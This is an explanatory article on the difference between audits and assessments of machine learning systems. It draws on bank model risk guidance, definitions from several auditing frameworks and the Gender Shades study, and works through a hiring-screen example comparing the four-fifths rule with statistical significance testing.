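# Model audits and model assessments: outside testing of machine learning systems and the accountability of auditors

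## Who examines machine learning systems, and why outsiders do

Model audits and model assessments examine machine learning systems, such as software that scores loan applications, ranks job candidates or answers questions in a chat window. An audit is a more official test against a stated policy, regulation or law, usually by an independent outsider, while an assessment is more informal and cooperative. Both exist because nobody, not even a system's builders, can tell from its design alone how it will behave in use.

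A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. If a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay, its developers collect records of old loans, choose a general form for the function, and run a training procedure rather than writing the rules themselves. The procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions roughly match what those borrowers did. The parameters of a simple credit score fit on a page, and a trained person can make sense of them. A large language model has billions, and a developer who read them would learn almost nothing about how the model will respond to a given request.

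Even a simple model can go wrong after release, because the world changes after its training data is collected. O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a chapter written for practitioners, lists new competitors, new regulations, changed tastes and pandemics among the events that make live data differ from training data. Users can also cause this difference deliberately. In 2016 Microsoft Research released Tay, a chatbot that adapted to what people wrote to it on Twitter. Users sent it racist and sexual material, and its posts soon consisted of the same. Its designers had prepared canned replies for some contentious topics, but these did little to prevent this, and Microsoft shut Tay down after sixteen hours and 96,000 tweets.

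### The parts of an examination

The audit of a company's accounts is the most familiar examination by outsiders, and it has the five parts that any examination needs. The subject is the accounts for one year. The criteria are the accounting rules in force. The evidence is invoices, bank statements and perhaps a count of the goods in the warehouse. The conclusion is the auditor's written opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules and give a fair picture. The readers are mainly shareholders and lenders, who will risk money on that opinion without seeing the evidence themselves.

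*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an AI audit using the same parts. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in a systematic, evidence-based way, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. Auditors use "assurance" to mean the justified confidence that readers get from the result.

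The criteria are usually the weak part of a machine learning audit, whereas accountants have had generations to argue over what counts as revenue. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early proposal for third-party auditing of AI, acknowledged that the field had not yet established techniques or best practices for it. Four years later, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), published by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, still treated criteria for audits and auditors as something that independent evaluation would require. Until common standards exist, NTIA wants auditors to disclose their scope and method so that readers can compare audits. Without criteria, an examiner can still describe a system, sometimes very usefully, but cannot pass or fail it.

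It also matters who does the examining. If the company's own finance staff check the accounts, they are a first party, because they belong to the auditee, the organisation being examined. An outside accountant hired to check the books and report privately to management is a second party, because the accountant works for the auditee. The firm that signs the published opinion is a third party, because it works for the shareholders and others who rely on the result.

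People do not use these labels consistently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise third-party audits of AI, defines the second party as a contractual counterparty, or someone the counterparty hires, who typically checks that a product meets the contract's terms. For example, a public agency that buys an AI product might have it tested for bias. The paper also records a disagreement over consultants. Some people would call a consultant a third party even when the company under examination pays the fee, while others would deny that such work is external oversight at all. Accounting has the same problem, because the company pays the firm that signs its accounts. Some outsiders with no ties to a company, such as journalists, academics and non-profit groups, have exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, though by convention people rarely call their work an audit.

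### How banks examine their own models

Most organisations that use machine learning start with first-party checks, which large banks have practised longest. For fifteen years the standard American text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter better known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. O'Reilly traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis.

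The letter's attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), covers far more than machine learning. It defines a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. It defines model risk as the potential for bad consequences when people base decisions on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even a sound model can be misused and do damage if a bank applies it to a product or market it wasn't designed for.

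The regulators' main remedy was "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. It depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence, and fails if any of these is missing. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to overlook problems, and one who cannot follow the statistics will miss the important ones. Even a skilled, disinterested reviewer will change nothing if the business managers ignore the reviewer's memos.

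Banks divide this work among what practitioners call three lines of defence. Developers, the first line, build the model, test it, and document its assumptions in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to follow.

Independent validators are the second. They are often data scientists as well qualified as the developers, but they did not build the model and should have no stake in the verdict. They check whether the theory and data suit the model's purpose, whether small changes to the inputs make the output jump, and how the results compare with those of other models. They also compare forecasts with what happened, which bankers call back-testing. For example, a trading model might forecast, for each day, a loss that the bank should exceed only one day in a hundred, or two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. If the validators count ten such days in a year, the model almost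 certainly understates the risk. If they count three, all in one week, they should still worry, because the model may not account for how bad days cluster. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to look at both the frequency and the clustering of such losses. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed.

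Process auditors form the third line, usually as part of the bank's internal audit department. They check whether the bank's inventory of models is complete, whether validation took place on time, and whether the validators had the skill and standing to report bad news, but they do not repeat the validation itself. They report to the board of directors. Staff who did some of the validation may not help assess the overall arrangement. The arrangement O'Reilly describes is recognisably the same as the one in the 2011 text, although that text never uses the phrase "three lines", divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance, and gives internal audit its own section.

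The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third bank regulator, as joint issuers. The agencies kept effective challenge in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and still expect expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. They no longer call for a review of every model at least once a year; the timing now varies with the model and its use. They judge validation by its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure", so a bank need not show any particular separation of departments. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still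 act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The revised guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, explains that both are new and developing quickly. Regulators partly filled the gap on 4 November with the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term the US government now uses for artificial intelligence in general. This framework for government bank examiners lists sixteen matters for them to consider, including "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge". It places no new requirements on banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out, and it lets them adapt how independent their checks are to how the AI is used.

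Banking has the best-developed tradition of internal checking, but it now rests largely on each bank's own judgement and has little settled practice for the newest systems. Outside banking, internal checking is more clearly optional. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that companies building the most capable AI models should set up their own third line, an internal audit function, which could give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, depends on individuals being able to spot bad practice, and can be captured by senior management.

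### Why internal checks do not satisfy outsiders

Capture is one case of a more general problem. A company that examines itself has an interest in the result. O'Reilly observes that organisations often evaluate their testing teams by the same criteria as their development teams, which encourages testers to hurry. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar pressure at AI developers, where a planned release date can push a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. This can happen without dishonesty, and people in a close-knit team tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Effective challenge should counter this, and perhaps it does in a well-run company. But all three lines work for the same employer, and outside readers cannot tell whether the challenge was real.

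A company can publish some of its evidence, and Brundage and colleagues think that AI companies should publish more than they do. But there are good reasons to keep some of it private, such as protecting trade secrets, personal data, and details that would help an attacker get around a system's safeguards. Much of the evidence also means little to non-specialists. In accounting, an independent auditor examines a company's private records, so shareholders can rely on the accounts without seeing the customer list. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which an independent examiner gets secure access to the private material and reports whether the company's claims are accurate.

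Compulsory publication might even do harm. Industry groups representing software companies and insurers told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to disclose their internal assessments. The groups' members would be subject to this requirement, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible and NTIA took it seriously. NTIA also accepted that insiders have better access to relevant material and that internal evaluation was at the time more mature than independent evaluation. It concluded that both are necessary, and that independent evaluators often start from the firm's self-assessment.

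The argument for outside examination that seems hardest to answer from inside a company is that its models can hurt people outside it. The regulators wrote in 2011 that model risk "is ultimately borne by the bank as a whole", and the harms they listed were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The 2026 text is narrower and refers to "adverse financial consequences". Under both, a bank gives most scrutiny to the models that matter most to its business. A scoring model for a small line of loans might lead a bank to wrongly reject a few thousand people who would have repaid. The bank loses a little interest and may reasonably rank the model as minor. The people it rejected lose much more, and because they never became customers, they cannot take their business elsewhere. Laws against discrimination in lending may protect some of them, but model risk management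 is not designed to measure their loss, and a bank could follow it perfectly without discovering that loss. The same is true for a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, who did not buy the car or agree to its testing.

Buyers also have reason to want an outside examiner, because most companies that build on an AI model cannot test it properly themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that if buyers have to take safety claims on trust, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, which puts the careful developer at a disadvantage.

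Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States, given access to AI models before release, identified safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is some evidence that outsiders can find problems, but it is limited because the testers were public bodies rather than private firms that depend on fees. The paper also compares AI with consumer products, company accounts and food, which all get more rigorous outside scrutiny, in many industries only after a disaster prompted it. The comparison makes outside examination look normal, but it doesn't show that the method will work for systems that change as fast as these do. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or would like to audit them.

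An outside examiner can provide assurance about a company that the company cannot provide about itself. But a reader who cannot check the company usually cannot check the examiner either. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, while clear ethical or professional standards for auditors of machine learning systems "barely exist as of 2023", in O'Reilly's words. This raises the questions of what an outside examination shows about a system and who checks the examiner.

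## How a model audit differs from a model assessment

People use the word "audit" for examinations that have little in common, so hearing that a hiring system has passed one tells a buyer less than it seems to. The O'Reilly chapter reserves the word for "an official testing and transparency exercise" against a policy, regulation or law, usually conducted by independent third parties who have limited interaction with the auditee. It is more tentative about "model assessment", which "seems to mean" a more informal, cooperative examination. This caution is reasonable because in 2023 the distinction came from how practitioners used the terms, and no authority had settled it.

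Carrier and Brown (2021), in *Taxonomy*, drew a firmer line based on financial accounting. Ryan Carrier founded ForHumanity, a charity that drafts audit rules for AI, and Shea Brown heads the company BABL AI. They objected that people in AI ethics were using "audit" for any close look at an algorithm, while accountants use the word much more precisely. Their scheme separates internal audit, audit, assurance, assessment and consulting, and the main difference between an audit and an assessment is whom the work is for. An audit involves three parties: the auditor, the auditee, and the intended users of the result, who are often the public. The auditor acts for the users, even though the auditee pays. An assessment involves only the assessor and the organization being assessed, and the assessor works solely for that organization.

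Because an auditor has a duty to strangers, it also needs a certificate of competence, applies rules that a third party wrote, writes a report for the public, and is liable to the users for a false statement of compliance. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed under its liability over Enron and WorldCom. An assessor tells the auditee where it falls short and how to improve, and has no comparable liability because it asserts nothing to outsiders. Carrier and Brown conclude that, by this standard, most examinations of AI systems up to 2021 were at best assessments or consulting, whatever the examiners called them.

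In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues adopt this scheme and apply it to four years of their client work. They describe an audit as serving society, users or some other body independent of the auditee, whereas an assessment is a non-independent service to the auditee, usually with advice on how to improve. Brown co-wrote both texts, so their agreement shows little about how widely others accept the scheme.

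Both texts also separate audit from assurance. An audit ends in "compliant" or "non-compliant", while an assurance may end in a score, a grade or a description. Hasan and colleagues write that an assurance is the same as an audit, "except that audit criteria are constructed to yield a binary output", and Carrier and Brown call audit "a specialized subset of Assurance". An examiner who grades a company against loosely worded principles, such as the OECD's principles for AI, therefore provides assurance without auditing.

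Carrier and Brown apply the word "binary" to rules, though, while Hasan and colleagues apply it to the output of the examination. A rule that all employees must take a training course is binary in Carrier and Brown's sense, because an auditor can settle whether all of them took it, however the company chose to run the course. Suppose an examiner checks fifty such rules and reports only that the company meets forty-seven. Carrier and Brown could call this an audit, since the rules are binary, but Hasan and colleagues would probably call it an assurance, since the result is a score.

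NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) uses "assurance" in the more useful sense, to mean what an audit or assessment produces rather than the service.

Hasan and colleagues define audits carefully, but one of their examples, a US congressional bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, does not fit their definition. As they describe it, the bill would have made companies that use automated decision systems perform impact assessments and disclose them. Under their definition, a company that examines itself is not conducting an audit.

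### Five tests

These definitions run together five properties that can vary separately.

| Test | Model audit | Model assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Someone has fixed them before the work starts | Examiner and auditee may choose or revise them as they go |
| Independence | The examiner has no stake in the result | The examiner may be an employee or a paid adviser |
| Whom the work serves | Outsiders who will rely on the result | The auditee |
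| Cooperation | The auditee supplies evidence and corrects errors of fact | Both sides work on the problem, including its repair |
| Conclusion | Compliant or non-compliant | Findings, scores and recommendations |

The properties usually occur together for good reason. Outsiders cannot check the evidence, so work done for them needs an examiner whom the company does not control. An examiner who has helped to repair a system has a stake in the repair. A verdict of "compliant" makes sense only against written criteria, preferably set before the testing. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that assessors who set no threshold beforehand have too much room to explain away bad results.

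But the properties need not occur together. A company that expects an audit next year might hire an outside firm to find out whether it would pass. The firm applies the auditor's criteria and answers yes or no, as an auditor would. However, the answer goes only to management, and the firm may spend much of its time helping to find and organise missing documents. Bogen mentions outsiders who help companies become "audit-ready" in this way.

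Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must undergo independent audits every year. The verdict can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any report that is not entirely positive must include suggestions for improvement and a timeframe. It seems unreasonable to deny that these are audits, so a definition of an audit should not require a binary conclusion or forbid the auditor from giving advice.

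The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to undergo "conformity assessments", in which an examiner may check, for example, whether the provider keeps sufficient technical records. Despite its name, a conformity assessment is closer to an audit than to the informal exercise that O'Reilly describes, because the law sets the criteria and the provider either meets them or does not.

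Cooperation is the hardest of the five properties to define. O'Reilly's phrase about limited interaction could mean that the auditor sees little or that the auditor does not help, and only not helping protects the verdict. A financial auditor may spend weeks in a client's offices, reading ledgers and questioning staff, without telling the client how to run the business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to interview staff and read governance records. They would also give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. Such contact improves the evidence, but it becomes a problem when the auditor starts designing the remedy for what the audit finds.

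Publication does not turn an assessment into an audit either. Carrier and Brown insist that audits be done for the public, "not just shown to the public". The hiring-software company HireVue retained an auditing firm, ORCAA, to examine the assessments it derived from video interviews, and published the report. According to Bogen, readers first had to accept a legal agreement, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were presented. Readers therefore could not tell how freely ORCAA had reached its conclusions.

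### Rival usages

NTIA defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. It then writes that organisations can audit their own systems, but in the next sentence limits the word to independent evaluations. It was probably repeating a common usage, which it attributes to its earlier request for comments, before giving its own narrower one. It may instead have thought that a team could be independent inside its own company, like bank validators who check models they did not build. A company that wants to call its self-examination an audit can quote the sentence about organisations auditing their own systems and leave out the restriction that follows.

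NTIA also allows audits that only verify a developer's claims. A developer that claims very little can pass such an audit very easily. NTIA also describes an alternative in which the auditor judges whether the system is trustworthy regardless of the claims. This is harder to cheat, but the result is much harder to reduce to yes or no.

RTAU (2021), a UK government unit, distinguished compliance assurance from risk assurance, which is more open-ended and requires judgement about which risks to consider. The unit wrote that independence is "not strictly required" for risk assurance and listed the "bias audit" as an example of it. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by someone independent (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). An employer that commissioned a bias audit in the British sense could therefore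 fail to meet the New York requirement.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the terms differently again. It calls an examination "assurance" if it is proactive, aims at improvement and may be voluntary, and avoids "audit" on the grounds that the word suggests something retrospective and punitive. For Carrier and Brown, assurance is a slightly softer version of an audit, with the same duty to the public. In the 2026 paper, it is close to what O'Reilly calls an assessment, except that it must involve an outsider.

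Brundage and colleagues use assessment as the general term and treat a frontier AI audit as one kind of assessment. Assessment covers evaluation, which means measuring or describing a system or an organisation, and verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In a frontier AI audit, third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models, and evaluate those companies' systems and practices against relevant standards.

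This makes access part of the definition, which it is not for O'Reilly or for Hasan and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, not merely validate the company's approach. This is understandable, since a company that picks its own test can pick an easy one. But letting auditors set criteria loosens the requirement that criteria be fixed, so two auditors might judge the same company by different measures.

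Bogen largely gives up on sorting by name and places each examination on two scales. One is the breadth of the question:

- Exploratory work looks for any harm at all, for instance through interviews with people whom a system may affect.
- Structured work goes through an established list of harms.
- Focused work investigates a single harm by several methods, such as a system's part in spreading intimate images without consent.
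- Specific work compares one measurement or practice with one defined requirement.

The other scale is independence, which Bogen says depends on how much control the auditee has over what the examiner may ask and how the findings appear. The two scales vary somewhat separately. For example, a journalist with no ties to a company may look for unforeseen harms, while the company's own engineers may measure one specific error rate.

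Bogen's continuous scale captures differences that a pair of words cannot. Bogen can rate two outside examinations under contract as moderately independent and still explain why one deserves more trust, for instance because the researchers who audited the hiring company pymetrics made their contract public. But the scale has no dividing line, so a legislator who wants to require an audit still has to decide how independent and how specific it must be. Bogen also treats cooperation mostly as a loss of independence, and has no separate measure of whom the work serves. That measure matters more than any other for an examiner who has no financial stake but reports only to management.

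### Hard cases

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before launch. A dedicated team of employees would work through five stages. In the first, scoping, the team would review what the product is for and whom it might harm. In the second, it would map the people and components involved and start a list of possible failures. It would then collect the documents the developers should have produced, test the system, and reflect on the results.

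They illustrate this with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when customers smile. The auditors notice that the booth, whose stakes look trivial at first, may fail people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

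The audit that Raji and colleagues describe is an assessment by most of the tests. They quote an engineering standard that defines an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance", but their auditors are employees who report mainly to colleagues and write some of the documents with product teams. The criteria are the company's own AI principles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague.

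Carrier and Brown count internal audit as independent because internal auditors are subject to the same rules on independence. But the version Raji and colleagues propose fits even that category badly. Carrier and Brown's internal auditors may send recommendations only to the board or designated officers, while Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors help engineers write missing documentation, which would leave the auditors poorly placed to criticise it.

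Raji and colleagues answer the charge that insiders lack distance by pointing out that outsiders tend to reach a system after launch, when it may already have hurt people, and often see only its outputs. Employees can inspect training data and intermediate models, and their findings can lead the company to abandon the product. To protect the audit's integrity, Raji and colleagues rely on procedure. They cite surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted method was among the best ways to get companies to respect an audit's results. Such a method gives a company's engineers good reason to accept the findings, but it gives outsiders less reason to do so because they cannot see whether the team followed it.

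Research without the auditee's help raises nearly the opposite difficulty. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined commercial software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female, and they called the work an audit. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for a balance of women and men and a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through publicly available services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, so they did not need the companies' cooperation.

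| Service | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the overall figure could have presented its product as ready for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. They repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which matched the European ones in resolution and included many lighter and darker faces. In that set, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

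The researchers clearly did this work for the public and did not take part in repairing the system. But they chose the criteria themselves. They took their basic measure from earlier evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute, and added the breakdown by skin type. No rule set how large a gap was acceptable, so no service could pass or fail.

Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's service came out best overall. She could not have audited Microsoft under Carrier and Brown's rule that an auditor may receive nothing from the auditee beyond the audit fee. Her employment does little to weaken the findings' credibility, because the researchers offered their set of portraits for download and others could repeat the test. Readers cannot repeat the work of an examiner who relies on a company's confidential records, so that examiner's financial independence matters much more.

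*Gender Shades* also seems to have changed the products. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the services and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. This difference suggests that naming the companies helped, though Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. The companies also knew which portraits the researchers had used, so their services may have improved less on other faces. Still, *Gender Shades* probably did more for the people concerned than a private certificate would have, even though it fails several of the tests for an audit.

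Cases where a consultant advises on a system and then certifies it are the easiest to decide, but the hardest to spot from the finished report. Suppose a software company hires a consultant in January to make its applicant-ranking system fairer, and the consultant recommends dropping job applicants' postcodes from the data. In June the company hires the same consultant to audit the system against a published standard. The audit has fixed criteria, a yes-or-no verdict and a public report, but if dropping the postcodes did not work, the consultant cannot report this without admitting that the January advice was bad.

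ForHumanity's licences rule this out by barring a licence holder from being both auditor and adviser to the same organisation within a twelve-month period. The principle is sound, but the time limit seems arbitrary. The system may still reflect the January advice two years later, and the consultant will still have a reason to defend it. A better rule would bar anyone from auditing a system that contains their own work.

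Assessors can adopt some of an auditor's practices without calling their work an audit. Hasan and colleagues first agree with the client on which algorithms and data to examine and what to publish. They then carry out a broad ethical risk assessment, which may lead them to recommend further tests. After that, they fix the scope of the bias assessment and the report to keep "some level of independence". This stops either side from dropping an embarrassing test partway through, although the client still has a say in which tests are included.

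### Whether the looser usage does harm

If "audit" covers all of these, a reader can no longer infer from the word that the examiner was free to report bad news, that anyone had set a standard, or that anyone is accountable for mistakes. Specialists already classify the same work differently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists the work of Hasan and colleagues among the many kinds of engagement that people have performed as audits, but Hasan and colleagues call it assessment. Bogen reports that METR, a research organisation that has tested models in partnership with AI companies, has had to clarify that people should not mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

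Loose use of the word "audit" does the most harm in law. If a statute requires an audit without defining it, a company can comply with the cheapest exercise that anyone calls an audit. Bogen also sees a danger in treating the semi-independent, structured examination as the norm, because it may crowd out exploratory work, which is how examiners find harms that nobody had thought to put in the criteria.

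There are good reasons for the looser usage, however. Finance, which Carrier and Brown treat as the source of the word's proper meaning, is only one auditing tradition. *Outsider Oversight* surveys audits in finance, environmental regulation and health, and finds their design "far from monolithic". In social science, researchers audit landlords by sending otherwise similar applicants of different races to ask about the same flat. Landlords do not hire these testers, and advance notice would ruin the experiment. Bogen traces many specific tests of AI systems to such housing studies. In that tradition, *Gender Shades* can properly be called an audit.

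The strict definition also favours ForHumanity, which drafts audit rules, certifies practitioners and licenses auditors. Requiring third-party rules and certified practitioners creates demand for these services. That doesn't make the definition wrong. But the definition would stop journalists and academics who have found serious faults from being called auditors, while allowing a firm with the right certificate to keep the title after a perfunctory job. And where no binding rules exist for a system, almost nothing would count as an audit, as Carrier and Brown more or less accept.

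The looser usage of "audit" probably does little harm in a research paper, where readers can see who did the testing and how. In a certificate or a sales brochure, the word may be all that the reader gets. It would be better to keep "audit" there for independent work against stated criteria on behalf of outsiders, and to be less strict about whether the verdict has two possible values or three.

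## What each one tests, with a worked example

An audit and an assessment are easiest to tell apart when both examine the same system. For example, a large employer might use screening software to fill warehouse jobs. Applicants upload a CV and answer a timed online questionnaire. The software scores each applicant, rejects everyone below a cut-off, and sends recruiters a ranked list of the rest. In one year, 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the software selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The employer wants to know whether the software is fair. An auditor has to make that question specific enough to have a definite answer, whereas an assessor starts by broadening it.

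### The audit

The best-known rule an auditor can start from in American hiring comes from 1978 guidelines by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). They compare each race, sex or ethnic group with whichever group has the best selection rate. If a group's own rate falls below four-fifths of that top rate, federal enforcement agencies usually treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

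A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from the group divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

The auditor must then decide which records to count. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the agencies wrote to explain the guidelines, exclude anyone who withdraws from the process, even informally. If another 70 people began the questionnaire but gave up partway, the auditor leaves them out. The auditor also checks the employer's list of the remaining 1,800 applicants against the software's records, in case a month is missing, and counts applicants as "selected" if they scored above the cut-off.

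The calculation is short:

- Men's selection rate: 300 / 1,000 = 0.30
- Women's selection rate: 200 / 800 = 0.25
- Women's impact ratio: 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83

The ratio is above 0.80, so an auditor who applies only the four-fifths rule concludes that the screen complies. The screen would still comply if it had selected eight fewer women.

A different criterion gives a different answer from the same data. A statistician would want to know how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the screen treated men and women alike. The screen selects 500 of 1,800 applicants, or 27.8%. If that were the true rate for both sexes, the gap between two groups of these sizes would vary by chance with a standard error of

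√(0.278 × 0.722 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.0212

The actual gap is 0.05, or about 2.35 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about twice in a hundred such years. The usual threshold is five in a hundred, so the difference is statistically significant. It also matters in practice, because 40 more women would have reached the recruiters if the screen had selected women at the men's rate.

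Under the EEOC guidelines, a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. An auditor who applied the full guidelines, and not just the four-fifths rule, might well conclude that the screen fails. The EEOC's answers describe four-fifths as a "rule of thumb" for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, and recommend calculating statistical significance when an employer makes large numbers of selections.

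Neither criterion is better in every case. If the employer had selected 30 of 100 men and 20 of 80 women, the ratio would still be 0.83, but z would fall to 0.74, well within the range of chance. Under the four-fifths rule, a single hire can decide the result. In one EEOC example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, which fails, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black selection rate the higher one. A significance test avoids that mistake, but it will often miss a large and real difference in a small firm, and it can flag a gap too small to matter in a very large one.

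The result can even depend on whether the auditor looks at the people selected or the people rejected. In another EEOC example, an employer turns away anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes easily. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away, and the agencies would consider this adverse impact.

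The choice of groups can matter even more than the choice of test. Suppose 100 of the 800 women are Black, and the screen selects 18 of them, a rate of 0.18. Men as a whole have a rate of 0.30, so however the auditor divides them by race, at least one group of men has a rate of 0.30 or more. The impact ratio for Black women is therefore at most 0.60, far below four-fifths.

Comparing applicants by race alone might not reveal this either. Suppose 120 of the men are Black and the screen selects 40 of them. For simplicity, all applicants who are not Black form one group.

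| Comparison | Lower selection rate | Higher selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 200 / 800 = 25.0% | 300 / 1,000 = 30.0% | 0.83 |
| Black applicants and all others | 58 / 220 = 26.4% | 442 / 1,580 = 28.0% | 0.94 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 / 100 = 18.0% | 40 / 120 = 33.3% | 0.54 |

The screen passes when applicants are compared by sex or by race, but it selects Black women at little more than half the rate of Black men. The EEOC answers do not require employers to make the third comparison. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but they added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. The table shows that this reasoning can fail, and Buolamwini and Gebru's results for darker-skinned women suggest that software can have this kind of fault in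 practice.

However, an auditor cannot simply test every possible grouping. If an auditor makes twenty comparisons where no real difference exists, on average one will still look significant at the usual threshold. It is better to choose the groupings before seeing the results, which also prevents the employer from picking the most flattering ones afterwards.

All these verdicts concern the same screen and the same year of applications, so whoever writes the criteria largely decides whether the screen passes. A company can exploit this by choosing a narrow scope that makes a harmful system look acceptable, a practice known as audit-washing.

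Criteria can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. On 9 December SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), an article for personnel managers, reported that the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding them. According to the National Law Review, the agency had earlier projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

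Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for disparate impact after the guidelines are gone. Contracts and laws can also use an impact ratio without relying on the guidelines, as New York City's law on hiring tools does.

### The assessment

A lottery that picked 28% of applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 and would normally pass the audit, but it wouldn't help the employer find good warehouse workers. The guidelines require an employer to produce evidence that a procedure is valid (for example, that its scores predict job performance) only if the procedure has an adverse impact. An assessor can ask for that evidence anyway.

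Hasan and colleagues divide their ethical risk assessment into two stages, identification and prioritisation. In the first, they list everyone the system could affect and every harm it could do them. They start with academic research on similar technology and media reports of people's experiences, then talk to users, designers, developers and support staff. They wait until the second stage to judge which harms are serious, because an assessor who ranks harms while still collecting them may discard an important one.

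For the hiring screen, those affected would include applicants, recruiters, the employer and the software company. The assessor would probably ask about the 70 people who gave up. Suppose the support team remembers complaints from some of them. A blind applicant's screen-reading software could not operate the questionnaire, and an applicant with a hand tremor ran out of time. The auditor left these people out because they had withdrawn. Even if they had finished, the four-fifths rule would not have protected them as disabled applicants, because the EEOC guidelines do not cover disability or age discrimination, which other laws address. A recruiter also tells the assessor that she and her colleagues rarely read past the first hundred names on the ranked list.

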